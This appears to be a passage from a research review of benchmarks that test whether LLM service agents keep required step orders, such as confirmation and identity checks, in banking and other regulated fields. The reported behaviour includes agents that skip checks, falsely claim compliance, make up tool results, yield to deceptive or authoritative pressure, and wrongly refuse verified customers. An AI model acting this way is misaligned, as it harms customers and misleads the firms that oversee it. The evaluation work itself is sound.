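Ten of the 18 models sometimes skipped the checkpoint. Four of these, including GPT-4.1, had perfect scores for task success on payments. They also had perfect scores on an older measure of handoffs that ignores order, presumably because the same pairs of agents hand over to each other elsewhere in the workflow. The eight models that never skipped the checkpoint included GPT-5.2 and several open-weight models that the researchers ran on a single Apple computer, so keeping this step didn't require the largest models.

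A bank would want to know how many payments skipped the confirmation checkpoint, rather than the average score. GPT-4.1's handoff score on payments averaged 99.96%, a loss of 0.04 points. A payment that skips the checkpoint still scores 88.9%, so it loses only 11.1 points. The average loss therefore means that about 0.04/11.1, or 0.36%, of payments were affected. Each model handled 1,250 payment runs, so GPT-4.1 must have skipped the checkpoint in four or five of them.

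The handoff score can also miss ordering errors, because different sequences can contain the same consecutive pairs. Suppose a supervisor should hand control to a confirmation agent, take it back, hand it to a payment agent, and take it back again. If the supervisor calls the payment agent before the confirmation agent, the run contains the same four handoffs and still scores 100%. A precedence rule would catch the mistake. This weakness doesn't undermine the study's main finding, since Huang and colleagues report that every hidden deviation followed the same shortcut, but the score alone couldn't rule out a misplaced confirmation in another system.

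### How many clean runs are enough

GPT-5.2 had no skipped confirmations in 1,250 payment runs. That doesn't establish a skip rate of zero. If an agent breaks a rule with probability p in each independent run, the probability of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

For 1,250 clean runs, the bound is 0.24%, or about one payment in 420. GPT-5.2 may skip the step far less often than that, but this test can't show it. The test also can't firmly establish that GPT-5.2 is better than GPT-4.1. If the two models were equally likely to skip the step, the chance of all five skips falling on the same model would be about one in 16. With four skips, it would be about one in eight.

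To show that the violation rate is below 1 in 10,000, a firm needs about 30,000 runs without a violation. If one violation occurs in those runs, the upper bound on the rate rises to about 1 in 6,300, and the firm needs about 47,000 runs in total, with no further violations, to bring it back below 1 in 10,000. Even at that rate, a bank that takes 1,000 oral error reports a day could miss a notice every ten days. If the checker catches only 90% of violations, the firm needs about 33,000 runs without a detected violation instead of 30,000.

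All this assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the calls the agent will handle, which the payment study gives good reason to doubt. The skipped confirmations followed direct requests such as "Process my payment", which the models apparently treated as consent. This wording clearly made a skipped confirmation more likely, though its effect was inconsistent, since GPT-4.1's score varied between the five repeats.

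Repeating a request shows how consistently an agent handles that wording, but very little about how it handles other wordings. The 1,250 payment runs came from 250 requests. If those requests were a random sample of what customers say, finding no skips would show only that fewer than about 1.2% of requests reliably trigger one. Huang and colleagues also refined the system's prompts using the handoff score and describe no separate requests reserved for a final test, so unfamiliar wording could produce more skips than they found.

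Suppose one customer in 200 uses a phrase that makes the agent skip confirmation half the time. The true skip rate is 1 in 400. A firm that collects 100 customer requests at random has a 61% chance of missing the phrase. If it does miss it, the firm could run each request 300 times, see no skipped confirmations in 30,000 runs, and conclude that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, when the true rate is 25 times as high. If the firm instead ran 30,000 requests from different customers once each, it could expect about 150 to contain the phrase and about 75 to end in a skipped confirmation.

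## How well models keep the order when it is only written in their instructions

Researchers have shown that prompt-only agents often break rules. In CXBENCH, the test that includes the disputed debit, seven models each handled 120 tasks, and the best got both the result and the process right in only 22% of them. Showing this took far fewer runs than the tens of thousands of clean ones a firm needs to show that an agent almost never breaks a rule.

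### Working out the next step

At each turn, a prompt-only agent has to infer which steps apply to the customer, which of them are finished, and what the results allow it to do. Any of these inferences can be wrong, even when the customer cooperates fully.

An agent can skip a step whose result seems obvious. If a customer asks to move $50 and mentions that her salary arrived yesterday, she almost certainly has the money. An agent that makes the transfer without checking her balance will usually be right, and the final records won't show that it skipped the check. The models in the payment study apparently made a similar assumption when they treated "Process my payment" as confirmation.

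An agent can also rely on a step that is no longer valid. Yu and colleagues describe an insurance call in which GPT-5.4-mini drafted a request to review a total loss and recorded two notices for that draft. It then replaced the draft with a corrected one, which the customer confirmed and the software submitted. Although the final record was correct, the grader found that the agent had not properly carried the notices over to the new draft. The agent had also never checked whether the caller had authority to report the loss.

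Finally, an agent can run the right check but misread what the result permits. A rule in *AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the first version of a test now called SOPBench, lets a motor vehicle office identify a customer by a correct password or a correct Social Security number. An agent that demands both will turn away customers it should serve. An agent that accepts an incorrect password because the customer supplied one has followed the step order but broken the rule.

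Better memory would not necessarily prevent these mistakes, because a model can correctly identify its current step and still choose the wrong next one. *Compile, Then Page* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which separate software tracked the procedure and the researchers asked four models which step they were on. All four answered correctly every time, including two that failed about half of their banking tasks with this software. One of those two, GPT-4o-mini, often kept making checks after the requested action had succeeded.

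An agent's claim that it followed the procedure is also weak evidence. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026) tests agents on office work governed by company handbooks of 20 to 124 pages. The typical failures it reports include skipped checks and agents' false claims of compliance.

### Seven models in six regulated fields

CXBENCH, from October 2026, has 20 tasks in each of six fields: banking, telecommunications, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits. GPT-5.4-mini plays the customer, answering from a private set of facts and confirming a draft if the details match them. It doesn't check whether the agent has followed the procedure, so it will confirm a matching draft even if the agent should not have presented it yet.

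Each model attempted each task once, for 840 runs in total. The final records were correct in 582 runs (69.3%), but only 116 of these (13.8% of all runs) also passed the process check. The other 466, four-fifths of the runs with correct records, were false passes.

| Model | Correct outcome | Correct outcome and process | Share of correct outcomes with a correct process |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 77.5% | 21.7% | 28% |
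| GPT-5.4 | 64.2% | 20.8% | 32% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.7% | 15.0% | 24% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 70.8% | 15.0% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.5% | 13.3% | 17% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 70.8% | 8.3% | 12% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.5% | 2.5% | 4% |

Outcome scores predict process scores poorly. DeepSeek-V4-Flash tied for first place on outcomes but came fifth when process was counted too. But with 120 runs per model, small differences mean little. The 95% interval for GLM-5.1's combined score runs from 15% to 30%, and only six of the 21 pairwise differences between models were statistically significant.

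Banking had the widest gap, with agents producing the correct record in 94.3% of runs but passing both checks in 5.7%. The gap was similar in government benefits (84.3% and 4.3%). In healthcare, agents produced a correct record in only 13.6% of runs, so the low combined score of 2.1% reflects unfinished tasks more than skipped steps. Telecommunications and utilities tied for the highest combined score, at 26.4%.

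These numbers come from a strict standard, under which a run fails if it breaks any one requirement, even one the grader rates as minor. An agent can therefore get most individual steps right and still score low. For example, an agent that met each of ten independent requirements 85% of the time would pass all ten in only about 20% of its runs, which is roughly the share of correct outcomes in CXBENCH that also had a correct process. A single missed step may still be serious for a bank if that step is the debit notice.

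### How many of the failures concern order

A run must pass both parts of the process check. In the first, fixed rules written in code check whether events happened in the required order, whether the agent had permission to use a tool, and whether the submitted details match those the customer confirmed. In the second, a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judges requirements that depend on wording, such as whether a disclosure contained the necessary information or whether the agent promised a result it could not guarantee.

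| Part that rejected the run | False passes |
|---|---|
| Language model judge only | 329 |
| Fixed rules only | 38 |
| Both | 99 |

For most of the 466 false passes, it is unclear whether step order was the problem. Fixed rules rejected 137 of them (29%), but some of those rules check permissions or mismatched details instead of order. The judge also assesses whether steps happened at the right point, so some of the other 329 may be ordering errors, but the totals do not separate these from badly worded or missing disclosures.

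The clearest count for a single ordering rule comes from insurance, where the agent must read the policy summary before it checks whether the caller has the authority to report a claim. Agents broke this rule in 47 of the 88 false passes in insurance. Unlike a plain precedence rule, it also counts as broken if either step is missing, so the 47 include skipped steps as well as misplaced ones. The order comes from an insurer's workflow, and the regulations that Yu and colleagues cite do not prescribe it.

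No single rule explains the low scores. When the researchers removed the insurance rule, Qwen3.6-Plus passed both checks in 24 runs instead of 18, the largest gain from removing any rule. Removing most of the other rules didn't change the six stronger models' scores, because the runs that broke those rules also failed for another reason.

The judge could be wrong. One software engineer reviewed 120 runs by GPT-5.4-mini, and the judge agreed with the engineer's verdict on 88.3% of them. It wrongly rejected four runs and wrongly accepted ten, so by this standard it was slightly too lenient, and its mistakes don't explain why so many runs failed. But the researchers had used the same runs to refine the judge, which probably inflates its measured accuracy, and the engineer was not a lawyer. They also had GPT-6 Astra judge 720 of the runs again, and the share that passed both checks rose only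 from 13.9% to 14.7%. This makes it less likely that the low pass rate is due to one judge's preferences, though two models from the same company could make the same mistake.

### Taking away the submission tool

In all these runs, the software submitted the confirmed drafts. When Yu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 its own submission tool and repeated the same 120 tasks, the number of runs that passed both checks fell from 25 (20.8%) to one (0.8%).

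That result is much weaker evidence for keeping the tool away from the agent than it looks, because the grader still contained a rule against agents submitting directly. It therefore penalized GPT-5.4 for using the tool the researchers had just supplied. After they removed every check on how submission happened, 18.3% of the runs passed. The remaining difference of 2.5 points could easily be chance, since the 95% interval runs from 10 points worse to 5 points better.

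The 18.3% figure covers less than it might seem to, because the checks that the researchers removed included the one requiring the customer's confirmation before submission, which is the order the software exists to protect. The comparison therefore suggests that GPT-5.4 did about as well on the other requirements, such as notices and promises, whether or not it could submit. It can't show whether the agent waited for confirmation when nothing forced it to.

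There is weak evidence that some runs filed a dispute the customer had not properly confirmed. When the researchers dropped only the rule against direct submission, nine runs passed, compared with 22 when they dropped all the submission checks. The other 13 runs failed a check on confirmation, on matching details, or on the judge's own conditions for submission. However, some of them may have failed only because the judge also objected to direct submission.

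### Asking questions in a fixed order

The ordered-response part of *FIREBENCH* (Zhang, Bei and colleagues, March 2026) is a much simpler test that isolates the ability to follow a sequence. A support agent gets a list of 10 to 15 pieces of information to collect. It must ask for them in the order given, one question per turn, and return the answers unchanged. The procedure has no branches, tools or legal notices, and the customer answers every question. A program checks the result of each of the 200 sessions.

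| Model | Sessions completed correctly |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3% |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 72.0% |
| Qwen3 235B Instruct | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus | 65.5% |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 63.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 61.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 61.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.5% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 53.5% |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 52.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 47.8% |

Even the best model failed nearly a quarter of the sessions, though errors on individual questions were much rarer. If each session has 12 or 13 questions and errors are independent, GPT-4.1 handles about 98% of questions correctly and GPT-5.1 about 95%. A firm that tested a few questions by hand would probably see no errors from either model.

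Reasoning before answering made little difference. Within each of the three pairs of models with and without reasoning, scores differed by at most 2.2 points, well within the range of chance for 200 sessions. But on another part of FireBench, which asks models to sort a table and return the top rows, reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score from 16% to 93%. Sorting requires many comparisons, which a model can work through in advance. A question list already states the order, so the difficulty is following it over many turns.

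A session fails if the agent asks questions out of order, but also if it changes an answer or asks for two things at once. Each model also plays its own customer, so a session the agent would otherwise have completed could fail because the customer gave more information than it was asked for. The scores are therefore an imperfect estimate of how often a model asks questions in the wrong order, but these failures would still count against an agent that had to follow a fixed identification script.

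### Checking before acting

SOPBench tests harder decisions, in which the agent has to make the right checks and then either act or refuse. Li and colleagues wrote each service's rules as both code and text. The agent sees only the text, and the code determines what the agent should have done.

A run passes only if every action was permitted when the agent took it, the final database matches the one that the coded rules produce, and the agent made the required checks before acting. An agent that books a driving test for an eligible customer without checking her eligibility therefore fails, even though the booking is correct.

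The researchers also varied which conditions were true. To book a driving test, for example, the customer must be old enough, eligible and asking for a valid time. A set of tasks might include one customer who meets all three conditions and others who each fail one, so the agent can't succeed by always booking.

In March 2025, *SOPBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had 663 tasks in five fields. GPT-4o passed 69% of them, and the six other models that took the full test passed between 31% and 49%. Reasoning models were tested only on the healthcare tasks, where they did much better. OpenAI's o1 passed 91.5% of these and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking 83.1%, compared with 73.9% for GPT-4o and 39.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By June, the test had grown to more than 900 tasks in seven fields. The reasoning model o4-mini-high did best, while other powerful models passed only 30% to 50%.

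In the March version, models most often erred by not following the required sequence of checks. Wrong judgments about whether an action was permitted were the second most common error, and incorrect databases the third. Errors in the tool calls themselves were rare. These results are more direct evidence about order than the CXBENCH totals, because the sequence test uses logged tool calls and doesn't need a language model to interpret them.

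In July 2026, Yu, Yin and colleagues ran newer models on 125 of the banking tasks. They left out nine that no agent had passed, some because of faults in the simulator. With the original text in the prompt, scores ranged from 60.8% for GPT-4o-mini to 85.6% for Qwen3.7-Plus. The best earlier results on the same tasks, including GPT-4o's, were 82.4%, about three points below Qwen3.7-Plus.

Even that gain may come from the software that runs the model as an agent. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, scored 5.2% on the official leaderboard for the full test but 65.6% in the new banking runs. The researchers attribute the difference to this software. Comparing scores obtained with different software therefore can't show whether models improved.

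They also tested whether better instructions would help. A program converted SOPBench's machine-readable rules, the source of the original prose, into pseudo-code, which is laid out like a computer program. The pseudo-code listed which tool could verify each condition, put any login that a check needed before that check, and included an instruction to refuse if a required condition failed. The whole text stayed in the prompt, and the agent still chose every step itself.

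With the new version of the procedure, DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved from 70.4% to 86.4% and GPT-4o-mini from 60.8% to 75.2%, while the other four models showed no significant change. Nearly all of DeepSeek's gain came from the 86 tasks it should have refused, where its failures fell from 27 to six. Adding just the names of the verification tools to the original text had a much smaller effect, so the layout of the procedure mattered as well as the information in it.

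A firm with a prompt-only agent should therefore try restructuring its procedure before concluding that the model can't follow it, although the researchers did not test this on procedures that exist only as prose. Even a well-worded prompt does not guarantee compliance, however, since DeepSeek with the restructured procedure still failed on about one in 14 of the requests it should have refused.

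### Business procedures scored on their results

Despite its nearly identical name, *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2026) is a separate test, mostly by researchers at Amazon. It has 2,411 tasks in 12 business fields. Industry experts wrote the procedures, and a language model refined them. The agent works alone from the procedure and the details of a case. The score depends on whether its final output is correct, so an agent that skips a step but still reaches the right answer gets full credit.

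The researchers built a simple agent that makes tool calls until it has an answer, and another that uses ReAct, a method in which the model writes out its reasoning between calls. Claude 4 Opus had the best average with both, at 68.2% for the simple agent and 72.4% for ReAct.

Accuracy varied widely around these averages, depending on the procedure. With ReAct, Claude 4 Opus got every patient intake task right but only 31% of the Know Your Business tasks, which involve verifying a company. No model got more than 58% of those tasks right. The agents seldom signalled that anything had gone wrong. The simple Claude 4 Opus agent marked 99% of the company checks as complete, although only 43% were correct, so a firm couldn't have used the agent's completion status to find the failures.

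Longer procedures were not always harder. Agents averaged 84% on a fraud procedure with 28 steps and 12 decision points, but 28% on a video annotation procedure with eight steps and two decision points. Only six of the video procedure's 26 tools were relevant. Removing the other 20 raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate with ReAct from 20.8% to 37%. In SOPBench, every model except GPT-4o also did significantly better with only the relevant tools.

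Firms can easily cut the list of tools, and doing so can prevent some violations, since an agent can't call a tool too early if it doesn't have it. But 37% is still a poor result, and the improvement is in final outputs, so it doesn't show whether the agent also performed more of the steps in the right order.

### Whether newer models do better

The tests above give conflicting answers about progress. The table compares older and newer models within the same test.

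| Test | What counts as success | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CXBENCH, October 2026 | Correct outcome and process | GPT-4o-mini, 2.5% | GPT-5.4-mini, 15.0% |
| FireBench, March 2026 | Questions in strict order | GPT-4.1, 76.3% | GPT-5.1 with reasoning, 53.5% |
| SOP-Bench with ReAct, 2026 | Correct final output | Claude 4 Sonnet, 68.7% | Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 63.3% |
| SOP-Bench with the simple agent, 2026 | Correct final output | Claude 4 Sonnet, 67.8% | Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 67.5% |

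The most encouraging comparison is between GPT-4o-mini and the newer GPT-5.4-mini on CXBENCH. The two models reached the correct outcome about equally often, but GPT-5.4-mini followed the process in six times as many of its successful runs, an improvement that would not have shown up in a check of outcomes alone.

FireBench found the opposite, and the gap of 23 points is far too large to be chance. This may be because developers have trained newer models to finish tasks efficiently, which would reward combining questions or skipping those that seem unnecessary, but FireBench doesn't test this. The two SOP-Bench rows show that agent design also matters. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did worse than its predecessor when both used ReAct and about the same when neither did, so a firm that upgrades its model may also have to change the software around it.

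None of these comparisons involves the strongest models now available. As of early December 2026, there appear to be no published results from a process check on Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. CXBENCH, the most recent of these tests, included no Claude or Gemini model as an agent, and its newest GPT agent was GPT-5.4. The current models are much more capable in general and may well follow procedures better. Given GPT-5.1's result on FireBench, though, a bank would be unwise to assume so without running its own procedures on the new model and checking the traces.

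## What happens when the customer pushes back

Most of the tests described so far gave the agent a cooperative customer. Real customers lose patience, dispute the need for a check or want to chat, and a few lie. Agents finish fewer tasks when customers are difficult, but it is harder to establish whether they also skip more required steps.

### Pressure and deception

Ordinary pressure comes from customers who are entitled to what they want and are tired of waiting for it. In a sample call from *IHBench* (2026), a test of how voice agents recover from interruptions, the agent handles this pressure well. The caller has already given her case number and asks the agent to be quick, then objects when it also asks for her date of birth. The agent explains that it needs both to match her record, and she answers.

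Other agents let the customer skip a required step. Balaji and colleagues describe a customer who doesn't have an ID number at hand and asks whether they can move on to the next step. The SOP required verification first. A prompt-only agent using GPT-4o replied that this was no problem and offered to check for an outage or discuss upgrades. The smaller GPT-4o-mini, working under an orchestrator, replied that it couldn't continue without the ID. The researchers chose these replies as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often either response occurs.

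The customer in this example was polite, and the agent may have given way simply because its training rewarded agreement. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues note in *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) that models trained on human preferences tend to agree with users even when the users are wrong. Dropping a check pleases the customer at once, while any harm comes later and may fall on someone else.

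Deceptive users want something they are not entitled to, such as access to another person's account. The agent may skip a required step because it accepts their unverified claim as proof that the step is complete. The customer's words and the tool results both reach the model as text in the same conversation, and nothing in a prompt-only agent forces the model to accept only tool results as proof. Honest customers can cause the same mistake if they wrongly believe they have already passed a check.

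Giving in to an impatient customer and believing a deceptive one break the same precedence rule, but a firm has to guard against them differently. An agent can often handle impatience by explaining the check or offering a human colleague. Against deception, it has to rely on the firm's records rather than the customer's claims about them. Deceptive customers can also call again after a refusal, so a low failure rate offers less protection against them.

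A customer who pushes back is sometimes right, for instance because she has passed the check. A fair test therefore also has to count the customers an agent wrongly turns away.

### Four kinds of difficult customer

Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, studied ordinary pressure in detail. They drew four behaviours from marketing research and from records of real conversations with language models, then built a simulated customer that could show each one:

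- Unavailable services: the customer adds three requests that the agent's tools can't fulfil, such as a window seat when the booking tool has no seat option.
- Tangents: the customer brings up personal interests and complains if the agent ignores them.
- Impatience: the customer may get angry when the agent reports a failure, or when it has all the information and still hasn't finished. Each new failure or delay makes an outburst more likely, and after the first one the customer stays sarcastic.
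- Incomplete messages: the customer writes only a few words or sends a message before finishing it.

The researchers started from τ-bench's simulated customer, played here by GPT-4.1-mini, and added modules that tracked which facts the customer had given and prevented it from ending the conversation too early. If the customer still left something out, the researchers reran the conversation, so the agent received all the information it needed in every run that counted.

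The researchers selected 89 tasks from MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues about booking restaurants, accommodation, taxis and trains, and built working tools for it. They also took 157 shop and airline tasks from τ-bench. Five models attempted every task four times with each kind of customer, and a run failed if the agent hadn't finished within 30 steps. The table shows the percentage of runs that succeeded.

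| Tasks and model | Cooperative | Unavailable services | Tangents | Impatience | Incomplete messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiWOZ, GPT-4.1-mini | 92.7 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 90.7 | 88.2 |
| MultiWOZ, GPT-4.1-nano | 23.6 | 16.9 | 9.8 | 26.7 | 14.7 |
| MultiWOZ, Qwen3-235B | 77.8 | 62.4 | 57.3 | 69.4 | 69.9 |
| MultiWOZ, Qwen3-30B | 48.3 | 47.2 | 27.2 | 41.0 | 26.1 |
| MultiWOZ, Llama 3.1 70B | 62.6 | 54.8 | 49.4 | 47.5 | 48.6 |
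| τ-bench, GPT-4.1-mini | 45.5 | 41.7 | 39.5 | 45.1 | 45.4 |
| τ-bench, GPT-4.1-nano | 12.0 | 10.0 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 8.0 |
| τ-bench, Qwen3-235B | 41.4 | 36.8 | 32.3 | 37.6 | 39.3 |
| τ-bench, Qwen3-30B | 27.9 | 26.6 | 20.4 | 24.8 | 30.1 |
| τ-bench, Llama 3.1 70B | 21.8 | 18.5 | 14.7 | 17.8 | 16.4 |

Tangents lowered the success rate the most, by an average of 29.1% (10.7 percentage points) relative to cooperative customers. The average relative drop was about 18% for incomplete messages, 12% for unavailable services and 11% for impatience.

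GPT-4.1-mini, the strongest of the five models, performed only slightly worse when the customer was just impatient. But when the customer was both impatient and prone to tangents, its success rate on τ-bench fell from 45.5% to 33.8%.

Firms that train a small model on their own conversations should include some with difficult customers. After training only on conversations with cooperative customers, Qwen2.5-3B completed 91.6% of MultiWOZ tasks for cooperative customers but only 61.2% for customers who asked for unavailable services. When the training set included difficult customers but was the same size, the model completed 85.7% of tasks for customers who asked for unavailable services.

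### Unfinished tasks and missed steps

All these scores come from an outcome check, so they don't measure how often pressure led to a skipped step, though the study's error counts give some indication of what went wrong.

The table shows the total number of errors of two kinds across the five models on τ-bench. There were 3,140 runs for each kind of customer, and a run could contain both kinds of error.

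| Customer | A required change is missing | The agent made a change that isn't in the answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 1,498 | 535 |
| Unavailable services | 1,579 | 600 |
| Tangents | 1,749 | 492 |
| Impatience | 1,564 | 527 |
| Incomplete messages | 1,589 | 522 |

A missing change means the agent left the task unfinished, which was clearly more common when customers went off on tangents. A change outside the answer key could be forbidden by the policy or just an ordinary mistake. These changes were no more common with impatient customers than with cooperative ones, so there is no sign here that impatience pushed the agents into forbidden actions. They were somewhat more common when customers asked for unavailable services, perhaps because agents tried to meet those requests with the tools they had.

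Some agents ran out of steps. When customers went off on tangents, GPT-4.1-nano failed 44% of its MultiWOZ runs this way, compared with 15% when they cooperated. The researchers allowed longer conversations for two of the models by raising the limit to 50 steps, but tangents still lowered their scores considerably.

Qwen3-235B sometimes made up the result of a tool call it had never made, which does amount to a missed step. On MultiWOZ this happened 0.33 times per conversation with cooperative customers and 1.13 times with customers who asked for unavailable services. These tools handled bookings, but an agent that made up the result of an identity check would have skipped the check while appearing to have done it.

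Shim and colleagues also removed the agent's option to transfer a customer to a human, which τ-bench normally allows, because agents used it so often. In an earlier trial of 240 runs, GPT-4.1-mini transferred 17 cooperative customers and 87 impatient ones. An agent that transfers impatient customers stays compliant, but it may save the firm much less work than expected.

### Authority, urgency, personal appeals and ambiguity

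*Beyond Goodhart's Law* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks how agents complete their tasks. Its test, MAC-Bench, turns 847 rules from privacy laws, the EU's AI Act and security standards into 4,128 scenarios in which following the rules gets in the way of finishing the task. An automated auditor examines the whole trace of each run. Many of the rules don't concern step order, such as those that require the agent to encrypt data or use no more of it than necessary.

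The scenarios apply four kinds of pressure: authority (the request comes from someone senior), urgency (a tight deadline), personal appeal, and ambiguity (vague instructions). Zhao and colleagues define an intensity scale from 0 (a neutral request) to 5 (a story of several paragraphs that combines orders from above, deadlines and personal stakes). They did not publish results for each level, so it is unclear whether violations rise steadily with intensity or jump at some point. Readers can still compare the results for no pressure, one kind of pressure, and authority and urgency together.

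| Model | No pressure | Authority | Urgency | Personal appeal | Ambiguity | Authority and urgency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 99.2% | 78.5% | 82.1% | 86.7% | 84.3% | 45.6% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 62.1% | 75.4% | 81.2% | 86.5% | 38.5% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 40.2% | 62.5% | 71.4% | 48.3% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 96.0% | 42.8% | 59.3% | 61.5% | 52.4% | 25.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.1% | 35.6% | 48.9% | 55.2% | 41.7% | 22.4% |
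| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.3% | 30.1% | 45.8% | 52.1% | 38.9% | 19.8% |

The percentages are compliance scores that weight each rule by its severity. A score of 40% means that the agent broke rules carrying 60% of the weight in an average run, not that it broke a rule in 60% of runs.

Every model scored at least 94% without pressure, and every kind of pressure lowered the score. Authority lowered it the most, by an average of 49 points, and personal appeals the least, by 29. In the full test of combined pressure, none of the 12 models tested scored above 52.1% for compliance. They still completed between 81.5% and 98.2% of their tasks, so checking only outcomes would have missed most of the violations.

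These figures probably overstate the risk from bank customers, because the pressure is largely organizational. An executive who orders an employee's assistant to skip a safeguard has a kind of authority that a caller doesn't. Urgency and personal appeals are closer to what a service agent hears every day.

The design of the agent also has a large effect on compliance. In the combined test, several agents shared each task and passed work between them, and GPT-4o's compliance score was 38.5%. It was 72.1% when Zhao and colleagues applied the same combined pressure to GPT-4o as a single agent that wrote out its reasoning before acting. They do not say which design they used to test each kind of pressure alone, so part of the drop from the single-pressure columns to the combined one may come from a difference in design.

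Pressure may work by making a model treat a firm rule as one consideration among several. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) reports this pattern in purchasing tasks, where signals from the organization led agents to weigh the costs and benefits of complying. The agents openly justified their violations, so a firm that keeps the full conversation has a reasonable chance of finding such cases afterwards.

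### Whether newer models resist pressure

The models in these two studies date from 2025 or earlier, and a company might reasonably expect current ones to resist customer pressure. The best evidence for this is an October 2026 experiment in which Basta and colleagues tested a real precedence rule. A support agent could change the email address on an account only if a system note showed that the customer had passed verification. The simulated customer then pressed for the change by claiming authority, saying others agreed, citing a source or repeating the demand.

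Five of the seven models, including GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro, never made the change without valid verification in 960 conversations each. They also served at least 98% of the verified customers, so they weren't just refusing everyone. Repeated demands caused no violations in any of the seven models.

The two exceptions were small models. Ministral 3B made 77 unauthorized changes in 960 conversations, most of them after a claim of authority. Ministral 8B made only 12, but it refused half of the verified customers, and another fifth of them received a false confirmation of the change.

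The experiment also shows that a model's willingness to back down in an argument is a poor predictor of what it will do with a customer's account. In a separate set of questions, Llama 3.3 70B abandoned correct answers in at least 96% of the conversations where a user pressed it to, yet it was one of the five models with no violations.

Llama 3.3 dates from 2024, so its perfect record can't be a result of recent progress. The task was much easier than a real procedure. It involved one check and one action, the system note gave the result of the check, and the agent had instructions to trust it. Some of the claims of authority, such as being a board-certified specialist, had no bearing on the request. All 30 scenarios came from a single template, so the 960 clean conversations are weak evidence about other situations.

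*Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues at IBM, 2025) tested models of GPT-4o's generation against users who set out to deceive them. The models sometimes broke even a simple rule to authenticate the customer first. GPT-4o did so in 2.5% of attempts, Llama 3.3 in 18.3% and Qwen2.5 in 31.7%. Llama's very different results in the two experiments suggest that a model can follow a rule every time under scripted pressure and still break it when a user is determined to deceive it.

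Stronger models have also done well when a client pushes for a particular judgement. In November 2026, *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (Wang, 2026) tested nine models on estimating a company's liabilities and similar items from its documents. When the company's finance chief disputed a correct estimate as too high without offering new evidence, the six GPT-6 and Claude models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, never lowered it in 269 trials. Two open-weight models also resisted the client but nearly always gave way when the senior auditor in charge made the same request. The experiment tested judgement after a single, fairly mild message, so it doesn't show whether these models would keep following steps in a required order.

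In MAC-Bench, however, the newer GPT-5 scored about the same as GPT-4o without pressure but lower under all four kinds of pressure, including 22 points lower under authority pressure. A firm therefore can't assume that each new model will resist pressure better than the last.

People also followed rules less often under pressure in *GAIN* (2026), which tested people and models on decisions where a rule conflicted with a goal. People followed the rule 71.8% of the time without pressure and 42% to 52% with it. GPT-5 mostly responded to pressure by referring the decision to someone else, which it did in 31.3% of cases without pressure and 54% to 72% with it. Breaking the rule was not always wrong in these scenarios, so the lower figures don't necessarily mean that people decided badly.

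Current models can probably withstand impatience and repeated demands when a single check has a clearly stated result. To show that a model resists pressure well enough in a regulated procedure, a firm would need to run the same tasks with cooperative, impatient and deceptive customers, and check in every run whether the model followed the procedure. The tests would need many different wordings and procedures with several dependent steps, and the firm would have to count wrongful refusals and transfers to staff as well as violations. *VAmoS Bench* (2026) uses much of this design. Its agent handles replacement cards for a fictional bank, and some of its 100 scenarios pressure the agent over verification and the order of steps. The benchmark can check whether verification came before the action.

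The firm should also report the results for customers who push back separately. Suppose 5% of callers push back, and an agent skips the identity check in 2% of their calls but in only 0.1% of the others. In 10,000 calls, it would skip the check about 20 times, and about half of those skips would come from the 5% who pushed back. The overall rate of 0.2% would look reassuring, even though the agent was 20 times as likely to skip the check for a caller who pushed back.

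## Long conversations and long instructions

An agent that follows the required order in a short call may fail to do so in a long one, even with a patient customer. Some calls are long because they have many turns, and others because tool definitions and results add to the tokens (word fragments) the model processes at every turn. The policy can also be hard to follow if it runs to hundreds of documents, because the agent has to search them to find the rules. A call can have one of these problems without the others. For example, one question about two years of transactions may add thousands of tokens, far more than twenty short replies would.

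### Why a transcript is a poor record of progress

A prompt-only agent works out which steps are complete by rereading the conversation, which mixes tool results with the customer's claims and the agent's own statements. The agent could write "I've verified your details" after a successful check, a failed one or no check at all. *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed* (Kundu, 2026) describes a Microsoft test that avoids this problem by grading agents on the records they leave behind instead of what they write.

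A completed step can also become invalid. When the insurance agent in CXBENCH replaced its draft, the two notices it had recorded for the old draft no longer counted, but they stayed in the transcript and still looked like completed steps.

Every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can process at once. When a conversation outgrows it, the surrounding software has to delete or summarize some of the text. Deleting the oldest messages is risky because identity checks usually come early. If the check is no longer in the context window, the agent may repeat it, which annoys the customer, or, worse, assume that it took place.

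A summary keeps more, but it can lose details that a rule depends on. "Customer verified" leaves out which customer, and "discussed written confirmation" could describe a proper notice or a passing remark. If the model writes the summary, it may also list a skipped step as complete, and it can no longer see the text that would have exposed the mistake.

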